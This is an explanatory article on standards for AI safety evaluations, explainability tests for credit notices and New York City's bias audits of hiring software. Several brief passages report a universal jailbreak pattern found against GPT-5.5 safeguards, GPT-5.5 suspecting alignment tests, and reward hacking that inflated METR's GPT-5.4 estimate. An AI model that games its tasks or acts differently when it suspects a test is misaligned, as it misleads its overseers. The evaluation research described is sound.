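# Standards for evaluating AI safety claims and the workforce that judges the evaluations

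## What it means to test an AI safety claim and to judge the test

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to gather evidence about what they can do and how they behave. For a long time, researchers ran these tests mainly to compare systems' abilities, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluations now also serve as evidence for safety claims, which are statements that a system has a property people want for safety, such as being explainable, unbiased or unable to help with an attack. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of certain systems, and AI developers publish test results to show that a model is safe enough to release.

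Testing for safety differs from testing for ability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that OpenAI's GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may be less safe, because it can produce harmful output, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 could not. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that current ones are not an adequate basis for claiming that a system is safe to deploy. Anyone who relies on a safety score therefore has to judge the test as well as the system.

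### From a claim to a conclusion

Suppose a company tells customers that its chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests. Someone had to decide what to claim, define the property to be tested, build a test, score the answers and draw a conclusion from the score. A mistake at any of these steps can make the claim false even if the test still gives a score of 99%.

The claim doesn't specify who is asking. A skilled attacker who spends a week on the problem challenges the chatbot far more than a teenager who types one blunt question, so a test made of blunt questions shows only how it handles the teenager. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published by OpenAI, whose own models outsiders test, bases the choice of test on the claim. To support a claim that safeguards withstand expert misuse, evaluators should try the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.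 When experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A vendor who sent each request once, in plain words, would not have found it.

The evaluator must also define "dangerous" and "refuses". A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may be dangerous from one person and routine from a nurse. A chatbot may decline in its first sentence and explain half the procedure in its second. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates the background concept (the loose and conflicting ideas people have of danger) from the systematised concept (a written definition that chooses among them). After these come the measurement instrument, here the requests and the scoring rule, and the measurements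 it yields. Without a written definition, an evaluator has nothing to check the instrument against. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers presenting benchmarks and found that more than half of the benchmarks rested on a contested definition or on none.

To run the test, the vendor needs a set of requests, say 1,000. The easy way is to write single questions in advance about well-known dangers. Most published safety benchmarks look like this. Yu and colleagues found that 81% covered only known, predefined risks and 68% used a single exchange with the model. A chatbot might refuse every request in such a set and still comply with a harmful one on the fifth turn of a conversation. It might also do well because its developer trained it on the same requests, which evaluators call contamination.

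Another language model often scores the 1,000 answers, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Automated judges make mistakes. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that an automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 answers. That task was subtler than spotting a refusal, but even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If the vendor's judge mistakes one in three harmful answers for a refusal, it records ten failures when there were fifteen. A pass/fail score also doesn't show how severe the failures are. Ten failures could be ten rude jokes or ten usable sets of instructions for a poison, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm.

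Finally the vendor draws a conclusion about the world from a score on a list. How much harm a 1% failure rate lets through depends on how often people make dangerous requests, which the test does not measure. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that fall in the category

Multiplying a model's failure rate on one type of request by that type's share of real use gives an estimate of how often users receive harmful answers. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic content. In a public collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up about 5 in 10,000 requests and hate about 14 in 10,000. Together these figures imply roughly 1 harmful answer about self-harm and 7 involving hate per 100,000 requests of all kinds, so a twofold gap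 in failure rates becomes a sixfold gap in exposure. The estimate assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which fails when an attacker tries again after each refusal. It is still a better guide to harm than the refusal rate alone, because a service that receives a million dangerous requests a year and refuses 99% of them still answers 10,000.

### Construct validity, external validity and reliability

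Researchers have names for these kinds of failure, mostly borrowed from psychology and the social sciences.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. A chatbot that refuses every request, even harmless ones, would score 100% on the vendor's test, so the test measures reluctance to answer and treats it as safety. The remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and count refusals of those as errors. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which follows a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues, calls this requirement discriminant validity, meaning that an evaluation must distinguish the property from similar ones. The paper also covers convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same property, and content validity, which is coverage of all the property's relevant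 parts. The vendor's test would lack content validity if it covered weapons but left out fraud.

The same paper leaves out another check, comparison with a measure that everyone accepts as correct, because no such measure exists for the properties it examines. The same is largely true of "danger" in a chatbot's answers. A doctor can check a cheap blood test against an expensive one known to be accurate, but someone checking the vendor's test has to build an argument from partial evidence.

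External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. It may not hold if the vendor tested in English and sold the product in Brazil, or tested one version and shipped the next. A product can also meet the vendor's specification, which a correctness evaluation would confirm, and still fail to protect real users, which only an effectiveness evaluation could reveal. Unlike a bridge or a drug, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform and found that it still answered correctly. OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model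 behaves when it does not suspect a test.

Writers use these terms in different ways. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan prioritized "construct validity" and explained it as how closely an evaluation mirrors real-world conditions, which is closer to what others call external validity. It is safer to go by what a report describes than by the term it uses.

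A test is reliable if repeating it, or changing who runs it, gives the same result. Chatbots vary their answers from run to run, and scores can shift with the wording of the requests or the version of the automated judge. Larger samples give more precise estimates. If the vendor had sent only 100 requests and counted 99 refusals, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 94.6% to 99.8%. With 990 refusals out of 1,000, it would narrow to between about 98.2% and 99.5%. Few evaluators report such ranges. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A narrow range doesn't make a test valid, because the interval covers only random variation among requests of the same kind. If a test leaves out fraud, repeating it won't show how the chatbot handles fraud.

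### Who runs the test and who judges it

The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the evaluation. The assessor, whom laws often call an "auditor", judges whether the evaluation supports the claim based on it. The two jobs are distinct, though one person can do both. International standards bodies separated them before AI evaluation became a policy subject. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certifying products of every kind, defines testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure, and review as considering whether that work was suitable and adequate. OpenAI likewise uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement about whether evidence supports a claim.

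A case in OpenAI's playbook illustrates how much judging a test can change its result. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how many hours they would take a person. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Finding them required access to the records of the runs and enough skill to recognise a shortcut, so a customer who saw only the headline figure could not have done it.

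It also matters on whose behalf people test. ISO/IEC calls testing first-party when the vendor does it, or when a consultant does it under the vendor's control. Second-party testers have a user's interest, such as a school trying out the chatbot before buying it. Third-party testers are independent of the vendor and have no interest as users. Most objections concern first-party testing. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said of the usual practice that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

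Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that people often use the terms for outside checking interchangeably. Assurance is the broadest term. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it for the whole process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. An audit is one part of assurance, in which an independent party checks something against criteria stated beforehand and issues a report. ISO/IEC uses the word more loosely and allows for internal audits. Certification is a formal third-party statement that a product, person, process or organisation meets a standard. If a vendor issues such a statement about itself, it is only a declaration. Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify.

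The last two are easy to confuse. A certifier might confirm that the chatbot's vendor meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for these certifiers. A vendor could therefore hold a certificate from an accredited certifier even if nobody involved had ever sent the chatbot a dangerous request.

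ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can be independent without being impartial. For example, an outside firm that the vendor does not control may still hope for next year's contract. Competence is the knowledge and skill to do the work properly. An accountant with no tie to the vendor may look through the 1,000 requests and fail to notice that 600 are rewordings of the same question, while the vendor's own engineer may notice at once but have a strong reason to keep quiet.

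Independence and expertise often conflict, because the people who know a system best tend to work for the company that built it. Bogen argues that low-independence work can be the most thorough because insiders have full access, while outsiders create pressure to act on the findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists independence and expertise as separate reasons to bring in outside assessors. A company that wants only the expertise can hire a consultant and keep control of the result.

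### Standards for tests and standards for testers

An evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to define, test or report a property. The UK government's introduction argues that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For the chatbot, a standard for definitions would say which requests count as dangerous and what counts as a refusal, so that two vendors who both advertise 99% mean the same thing. A test-method standard would cover how to choose requests, how many attempts to allow an attacker and how to check the automated judge against human experts. A reporting standard would require the vendor to disclose what it did. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, would have evaluators state what opportunities or risks they are testing for and what kind of use the test represents. An assessor needs the test report to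 recognise a bad test, though reporting rules do not improve the test itself.

None of these sets the pass mark. Whether 99% is good enough depends on what the other 1% contains and who bears the harm, and people who agree on how to measure a system may still disagree about that. The UK government's list of standards therefore has a separate category for performance thresholds, and its worked example, a bias audit, raises the question of whether some bias is acceptable. Bogen recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run the test, since a vendor who picks the threshold afterwards can always pass.

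Other standards apply to the people and firms who test, and describe the training, conduct and independence an assessor needs. They can lead to certificates for individuals or accreditation for firms, and the British government is now considering both for AI. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, points to one existing standard, ISAE 3000, which sets out how to carry out assurance work on many subjects, but says it is open to debate whether this is sufficient for AI.

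Standards for test methods and standards for the people and organisations that use them cannot replace each other. An accredited laboratory may faithfully follow a poor method, and untrained staff may apply a careful method but be unable to interpret the result. Buyers currently cannot rely on either kind of standard with much confidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that technical standards for AI were still developing, that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance was hard to judge, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of those certificates.

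In the chatbot's case, no rule required the 99% figure, the vendor wrote and marked the test, and the customer who read the advertisement could not tell whether the test was any good. The answers differ for a hiring tool, a medical system or a new model from a leading laboratory, but the questions are the same: what did the rule or commitment require, how did anyone test for it, and who could tell whether the test was good?

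## Explainability: a required property that researchers measure in different ways

An AI system is explainable, roughly, if people can understand how it works or why it reached a particular decision. Many modern systems learn from data how to weigh hundreds of inputs, and even their developers cannot tell from the finished model why it made a particular decision. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore design methods for generating explanations, such as a list of the factors that counted most. Some laws require such explanations, so a company may have to show that its system provides them. Anyone who receives that evidence must judge whether it supports the company's claim, as must a customer who reads that a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests.

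### What the law requires

For about half a century, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States that turn down an application to give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rule and its purpose as a demand for faithfulness, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect how the model behaved for that applicant. If the model marked someone down for missed payments, a notice that blames a short credit history is wrong even if the history is short.

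Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classes most systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a European lender could come under both articles.

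These duties call for different evidence. The American duty depends mainly on whether the stated reason is true, and a technical comparison of the explanation with the model gives direct evidence of that. The European duties also depend on whether people can understand the explanation, which is hard to establish without testing it on them. Neither law names a conclusive test, so research is the obvious place to look for one.

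### How researchers describe and test explainability

Mina Narayanan, Christian Schoeberl and Tim Rudner reviewed explainability research for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (February 2025). They chose papers on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or products, because these systems often come with explanations. They studied published research because developers do not always disclose their own evaluations, and because research methods can guide what developers do. For each paper, they recorded how the researchers described explainability and tested their claims about it.

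The descriptions of explainability fell into four kinds. Some relied on other principles, some focused on the system's technical design, some said its purpose was to provide a rationale for each recommendation, and some named the outcomes it should produce. One team might call a film service explainable because it is transparent, and another because an engineer can inspect the structure of its model. A third might point to the line "because you watched *Alien*", and a fourth to users choosing films they enjoy more. The same service could satisfy one description and fail another. The papers also did not clearly separate explainability from interpretability. Some specialists reserve "interpretable" for models that people can follow by design and "explainable" for opaque models with an explanation added afterwards, but many use the words interchangeably.

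CSET found five approaches to evaluation, which papers often combined: case studies, comparative evaluations, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025), an article for the audit firm BABL AI, reports that 88% of papers used case studies, 63% comparative evaluations, 19% surveys and 4% operational evaluations, but gives no figure for parameter tuning. CSET's executive summary has no percentages, but it describes the same imbalance, in which papers "strongly favor" evaluations of correctness over evaluations of effectiveness.

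Case studies and comparative evaluations mostly test correctness, meaning whether the system meets its designers' specification. Parameter tuning belongs with them because it needs no users. Surveys and operational evaluations involve the people the explanation is meant for, so they can test effectiveness. Both kinds are useful. A developer who skips correctness tests may ship an explanation that misdescribes the model, and users would have no way to notice.

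### How often researchers test explanations on people

CSET looked closely at one field, while Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, counted papers across all fields in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. Their first search collected every paper with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in its title or abstract, which gave 18,254. A second search kept only the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people scored each of these by hand. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested the explanations on people in some form.

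The paper's title is based on a share of 0.7% (128 of 18,254). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article gives 126, which rounds to the same share. Suh told the Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, for two reasons. One is that the 18,254 papers were selected for using the vocabulary of explainability, and some never claim that ordinary users will understand anything. A biologist may use an explanation method to find out which genes a model relies on, and colleagues can check that result directly. Suh and colleagues acknowledge such papers but think they are a small minority. The other reason is that nobody on the team read the roughly 18,000 papers that the second search removed. Its list of phrases did not include "user study", the usual name for this kind of research, so a paper that announced a user study in its abstract would be removed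 unless it also used a listed phrase. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) analyses 607 explainable AI papers that feature user studies, nearly five times as many as the Laboratory counted.

Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested with users. That figure is probably closer to the truth for mainstream research, and it roughly matches the 19% that Werner reports for surveys. The Laboratory's more telling result doesn't depend on the 18,254. Of the 237 papers whose titles or abstracts used the language of human testing, 109 (46%) had not tested the explanations on anyone.

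The tests that did take place varied in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some studies only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, and many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts.

### One refusal, tested five ways

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%. A separate tool writes the refusal notice and names the main reason. In this example, the model uses only two factors, and the numbers are invented.

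| Credit history | Recent credit inquiries | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Few | 5% | Approve |
| Long | Many | 30% | Refuse |
| Short | Few | 40% | Refuse |
| Short | Many | 45% | Refuse |

Maria has a short credit history and many inquiries, so the model estimates her risk at 45%. To find the main reason, the tool compares her with an approved applicant at 5% and divides the 40-point gap between the two factors. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. If history changes first, the risk rises by 35 points, and inquiries then add 5. If inquiries change first, they add 25 points, and history then adds 15. On average, history accounts for 25 points and inquiries for 15, so the notice gives her short credit history as the main reason. Real proposals work similarly.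 *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) works through a refused application in which credit age accounts for about 59% of the gap and inquiries in the past year for about 31%.

A case study would show a few notices like Maria's next to the applicants' records, and the notices would look sensible. For a comparative evaluation, the developers might test their tool against a rival that names the inquiries instead, using two common measures of faithfulness adapted to this model. Sufficiency is how much of the score remains when the factor that isn't named returns to normal. Maria's risk falls from 45% to 40% with history alone and to 30% with inquiries alone, so history explains more. Comprehensiveness is how far the risk falls when the named factor returns to normal. It falls by 15 points for history and 5 for inquiries, so the lender's tool does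 better on both measures. For parameter tuning, the developers might vary which approved applicants they use for comparison and keep the version that scores best, and the tool would then have passed every evaluation that doesn't involve a user.

A loan officer who reads the notice would reasonably expect the model to approve someone with a long history, but the table shows that it refuses such a person if they have many inquiries. Maria could wait three years until her history is long, keep shopping around for credit, apply again and be refused again. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls this problem "reasons without recourse" and proposes to score each factor by the probability that a randomly chosen change to it would bring approval. In Maria's case that probability is zero for each factor on its own, because she has to change both. The notice correctly named the largest factor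 but didn't tell her this. Lenders often name up to four factors, and a longer list would help, but a list of two still wouldn't tell her whether fixing one is enough.

Real people also struggle with faithful explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 participants a series of charts with highlighted regions that marked what a simulated AI had used to classify each one. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more. The researchers built the AI, so they knew the right explanation and could make the highlights 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accurate. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, so faithfulness mattered, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described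 the wrong rule when asked what the AI had used. Unlike loan officers, the participants had no background knowledge to draw on, so the numbers may not carry over to lending. The experiment is still good evidence that a faithful explanation does not guarantee understanding.

The lender might next survey applicants on whether they found the notice satisfying. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, warn against relying on the answers. They gave online workers chess puzzles with advice from an AI assistant. One group received no explanations, one received useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and one received empty ("placebic") ones such as "This move is the most advantageous". In a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations scored significantly higher than those who had received empty ones, but the two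 groups' satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly.

The paper's data do not support the broader claim in its abstract that most explanations, whatever their quality, increase user satisfaction. People who received no explanation were about as satisfied as everyone else, and the researchers report that their hypothesis on this point failed. They suspect the explanations annoyed some users because the screen blurred each time one appeared. Earlier work does offer some support for the general idea, including a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a nutrition app.

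A second experiment supported the narrower finding that ratings do not separate useful explanations from empty ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same three researchers asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security pensions. Those who had practised with useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had practised with empty ones, but again did not rate the explanations as more satisfying. With groups of 63 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference in ratings. Both experiments also taught people a task, while a credit notice explains a decision. Even so, a notice that read "your application did not meet our criteria" might well get the same ratings as one that gave Maria real information.

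An operational evaluation would have revealed the problem. The lender could check whether applicants who acted on their notices were later approved, or ask loan officers to predict decisions on new files. Such tests take months and require access to real customers, which helps explain why so few papers attempt them.

The tests of correctness can also contradict each other. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness agreed about Maria, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed. They also examine a third test, infidelity, which measures how well an explanation predicts changes in the model's score when the inputs change slightly. For each pair of tests, they construct a case in which the two tests rank two explanations in opposite orders. A lender could therefore pick the test that favours its tool.

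### The argument for standards and for people who can judge

CSET concludes that policymakers "would do well to invest in standards" for AI safety evaluations and in a workforce that can judge those evaluations in different contexts. This conclusion depends on a chain of premises, some much better supported than others.

Credit rules and the AI Act clearly rely on explainability, but researchers mean different things by the word. There is strong evidence of this well beyond recommendation systems. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) examined eleven surveys of the field. One of them, by Pawlicki and colleagues, identified close to a hundred metrics, with several papers using the same name for different calculations.

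CSET's argument also depends on the premise that researchers mostly test correctness and neglect effectiveness. CSET found support for this in its review of research on recommendation systems, but warns that further work must determine whether it holds elsewhere. In cancer imaging, explanations also often go untested, but researchers do not favor tests without people. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* describes a review of 371 publications, of which 178 did not validate their explanations. Of the 193 that did, 104 used checks by experts or users, the most common method, and only 10 used quantitative metrics. In many of the checks by experts or users, a medical user judged whether an explanation looked plausible, which shows neither that it matches the model nor that it improves a diagnosis.

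Another premise is that companies evaluate their systems as researchers do. CSET treats this as an open question, and it is probably the weakest premise. One piece of evidence for it comes from credit, where Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its notices. The procedure is based on the same Shapley method that academics have long studied. However, one proposal from one industry is weak evidence of what most companies do.

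If these premises hold, a company can comply with an explainability rule by using a test that gives no information about the people the rule was meant to help, as Maria's lender could. The review shows that researchers disagree, but it does not compare fields with and without standards, so it does not establish that a standard would solve the problem. A committee that sets a standard before the science has settled could also make the wrong metric compulsory.

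The case for a workforce also rests on the premise that the right test depends on the context. CSET's data are only indirectly relevant to this premise, because the review examined papers, not how well people judge them. The best support comes from an apparent objection to the whole argument.

The objection to a single required test is that it would suit only one audience. On this view, explanations serve different people, so researchers ought to describe and measure them differently. A loan applicant wants to know what to change, while the loan officer wants to know when to overrule the model. An engineer wants to find bugs, and a regulator wants to know whether the stated reason is true. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) lists seven aims that explanations can have, including trust, persuasiveness and helping users make good decisions, and warns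 that they can conflict. For example, a persuasive explanation can lead a customer to a bad choice. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and set different goals for novices, who need to use a system responsibly, and for data experts, who need to perform well with it.

The objection is right about a single test, but it does not excuse the papers in CSET's review that never tested effectiveness for any audience, and it does not help a reader who can't tell which audience a result concerns. A standard can address both problems by requiring evaluators to state whom the explanation is for, what that person should be able to do with it, and how they tested that. Someone then has to decide whether the test suits the stated purpose. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025)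 reduces that decision to three questions: what exactly someone claims, what they actually tested, and whether the two match. For Maria's lender, the faithfulness tests match the claim "our notices state the true main reason" but not the claim "our notices help customers obtain credit", although both could appear in the same brochure with the same score beside them. More audiences require more of these decisions, so the objection weakens the case for a uniform test but strengthens the case for trained assessors.

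### Attempts at repair

NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, tried to define explainability in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under its principles, a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, make them meaningful to the people who receive them, reflect its own process accurately, and operate only within the conditions for which its developers designed it. The principles separate an explanation's accuracy from whether its recipient understands it, which many of the papers in CSET's review failed to do. An empty notice might meet the requirement to supply a reason, but it would not be meaningful. Maria's notice is accurate as far as it goes, but it would be hard to call meaningful if the lender judged it by what she could do with it. NIST presents the principles as a roadmap for later measurement. They contain no test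 procedure or pass mark, so two lenders could both claim to follow them based on very different evidence.

Shanklin and colleagues examine the choices built into existing tests of faithfulness. They argue that any such test has to settle which comparisons to make, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. For the lender, the first choice includes which approved applicants to compare Maria with. The setting can justify some of these choices. For example, a credit notice is short and must give principal reasons, so it makes sense to test a short list of reasons. When the researchers applied their method to the bank's procedure, they found that the rules and purpose of the notice supported some of the procedure's choices and left others open. The method doesn't determine which of several conflicting tests is right, but it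 gives an assessor specific questions to ask the lender.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose the XAI Evaluation Card, a standard reporting form that researchers would fill in when they introduce a new metric. It is modelled on the "model cards" that many AI developers publish to document their models. Researchers would name the property the metric is meant to measure and state whether the metric involves users, domain experts or no people. They would also list its assumptions, the evidence that it works and when it fails. In two unusual fields, they would explain how a method could score well without improving the explanation, and which metric takes priority when two conflict, and why. Those answers would help anyone assessing Maria's lender.

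The card has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It does not require any particular test, and it does not settle what a good explanation is or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. It applies to researchers who propose metrics, so a lender that uses an existing metric would not have to complete a card. The card's authors suggest that conferences start with voluntary use, and they think the strongest way to enforce it would probably be to have reviewers insist on it.

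The paper's sample card shows why someone competent still has to read the cards. It is filled in for deletion AUC, a popular metric that removes the factors an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and plots the model's confidence after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so in the metric's usual form a small area under the curve is good. The sample card treats a large area as good. For instance, it lists the risk that a method could earn a high score by choosing factors whose removal makes the input look unnatural and so lowers the model's confidence. A company that followed the card would rank its explanations in the wrong order. Someone who knows the metric would notice the mistake, but a reviewer who checked only that every field had an entry would approve the card.

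## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Unlike the laws on explanations, which let companies and their assessors choose a test, New York City's rules for hiring software prescribe a test and its formula. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers and employment agencies to use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

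### What the law covers

The law applies to software that learns from data and gives each candidate a simple output, such as a score, a tag or a place in a ranking. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), it applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts the software's score as 60% of the decision and an interview as 40% needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights does not. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the law also doesn't cover decisions about pay or dismissal, or software that searches for people who haven't yet applied.

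An employer covered by the law must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's results, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

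### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward, and the impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's worked example, a tool that screens résumés selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 0.470 ÷ 0.480, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for the fourteen combinations of those categories with sex. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

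Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. The city adopted the calculation but not the threshold. In a second worked example, a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's outcome.

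### The case for a fixed formula and the case against it

The impact ratio is easy to calculate because it requires only counts of applicants and of those selected. The auditor needs no access to the model, which usually belongs to a vendor, and anyone can check the arithmetic from the published table. Every employer uses the same formula, so a job seeker or regulator can at least compare two tools, and a vendor can't try several metrics and report the most flattering one, as Maria's lender could with its explanations.

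The main objection concerns construct validity, because a ratio of 1.00 means that the tool selects groups at equal rates, not that it treats people fairly. With enough applicants, a tool that picked résumés at random would score close to 1.00 despite being useless. A low ratio may come from a biased tool or from a real difference in relevant experience between the groups that applied. Under New York State law, an employer can defend a tool with a discriminatory effect by showing that it is job-related and necessary and that no less discriminatory practice would serve, but the ratio doesn't show whether that defense holds.

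The formula also treats lenient and selective tools differently. Suppose a first screen passes 99% of men and 95% of women. The impact ratio for women is 0.96, which looks close to parity, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men. The median rule for scores can also hide a disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

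When a group is small, selecting one more person can change its ratio considerably. In the department's résumé example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Had it selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule doesn't require a margin of error. It does let the auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the employer must then publish the group's numbers and the auditor's reason for omitting the ratio. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing because the group fell below 2%, and most of these were for indigenous groups.

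The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so the audits don't measure bias by age or disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for that. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the range of groups covered among the areas where other cities should improve on New York's law. Their firm, Eticas.ai, built software to automate these audits.

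### How pooled data can mislead

The formula can also give the wrong answer when an auditor combines data from several employers. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 200 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 45 of 250 (18%) | 63 of 250 (25.2%) | 1.00 |

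At each employer, women advance at 60% of the rate of men. In the pooled data, women have the higher selection rate and men have an impact ratio of 0.71 (18 ÷ 25.2), so the audit seems to show bias against men. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most women applied to employer B, which selects a far larger share of its applicants. The pooled rates reflect both how the tool treats women and where women applied. Weighting the two employers equally would give selection rates of 30% for men and 18% for women, and an impact ratio of 0.60 for women.

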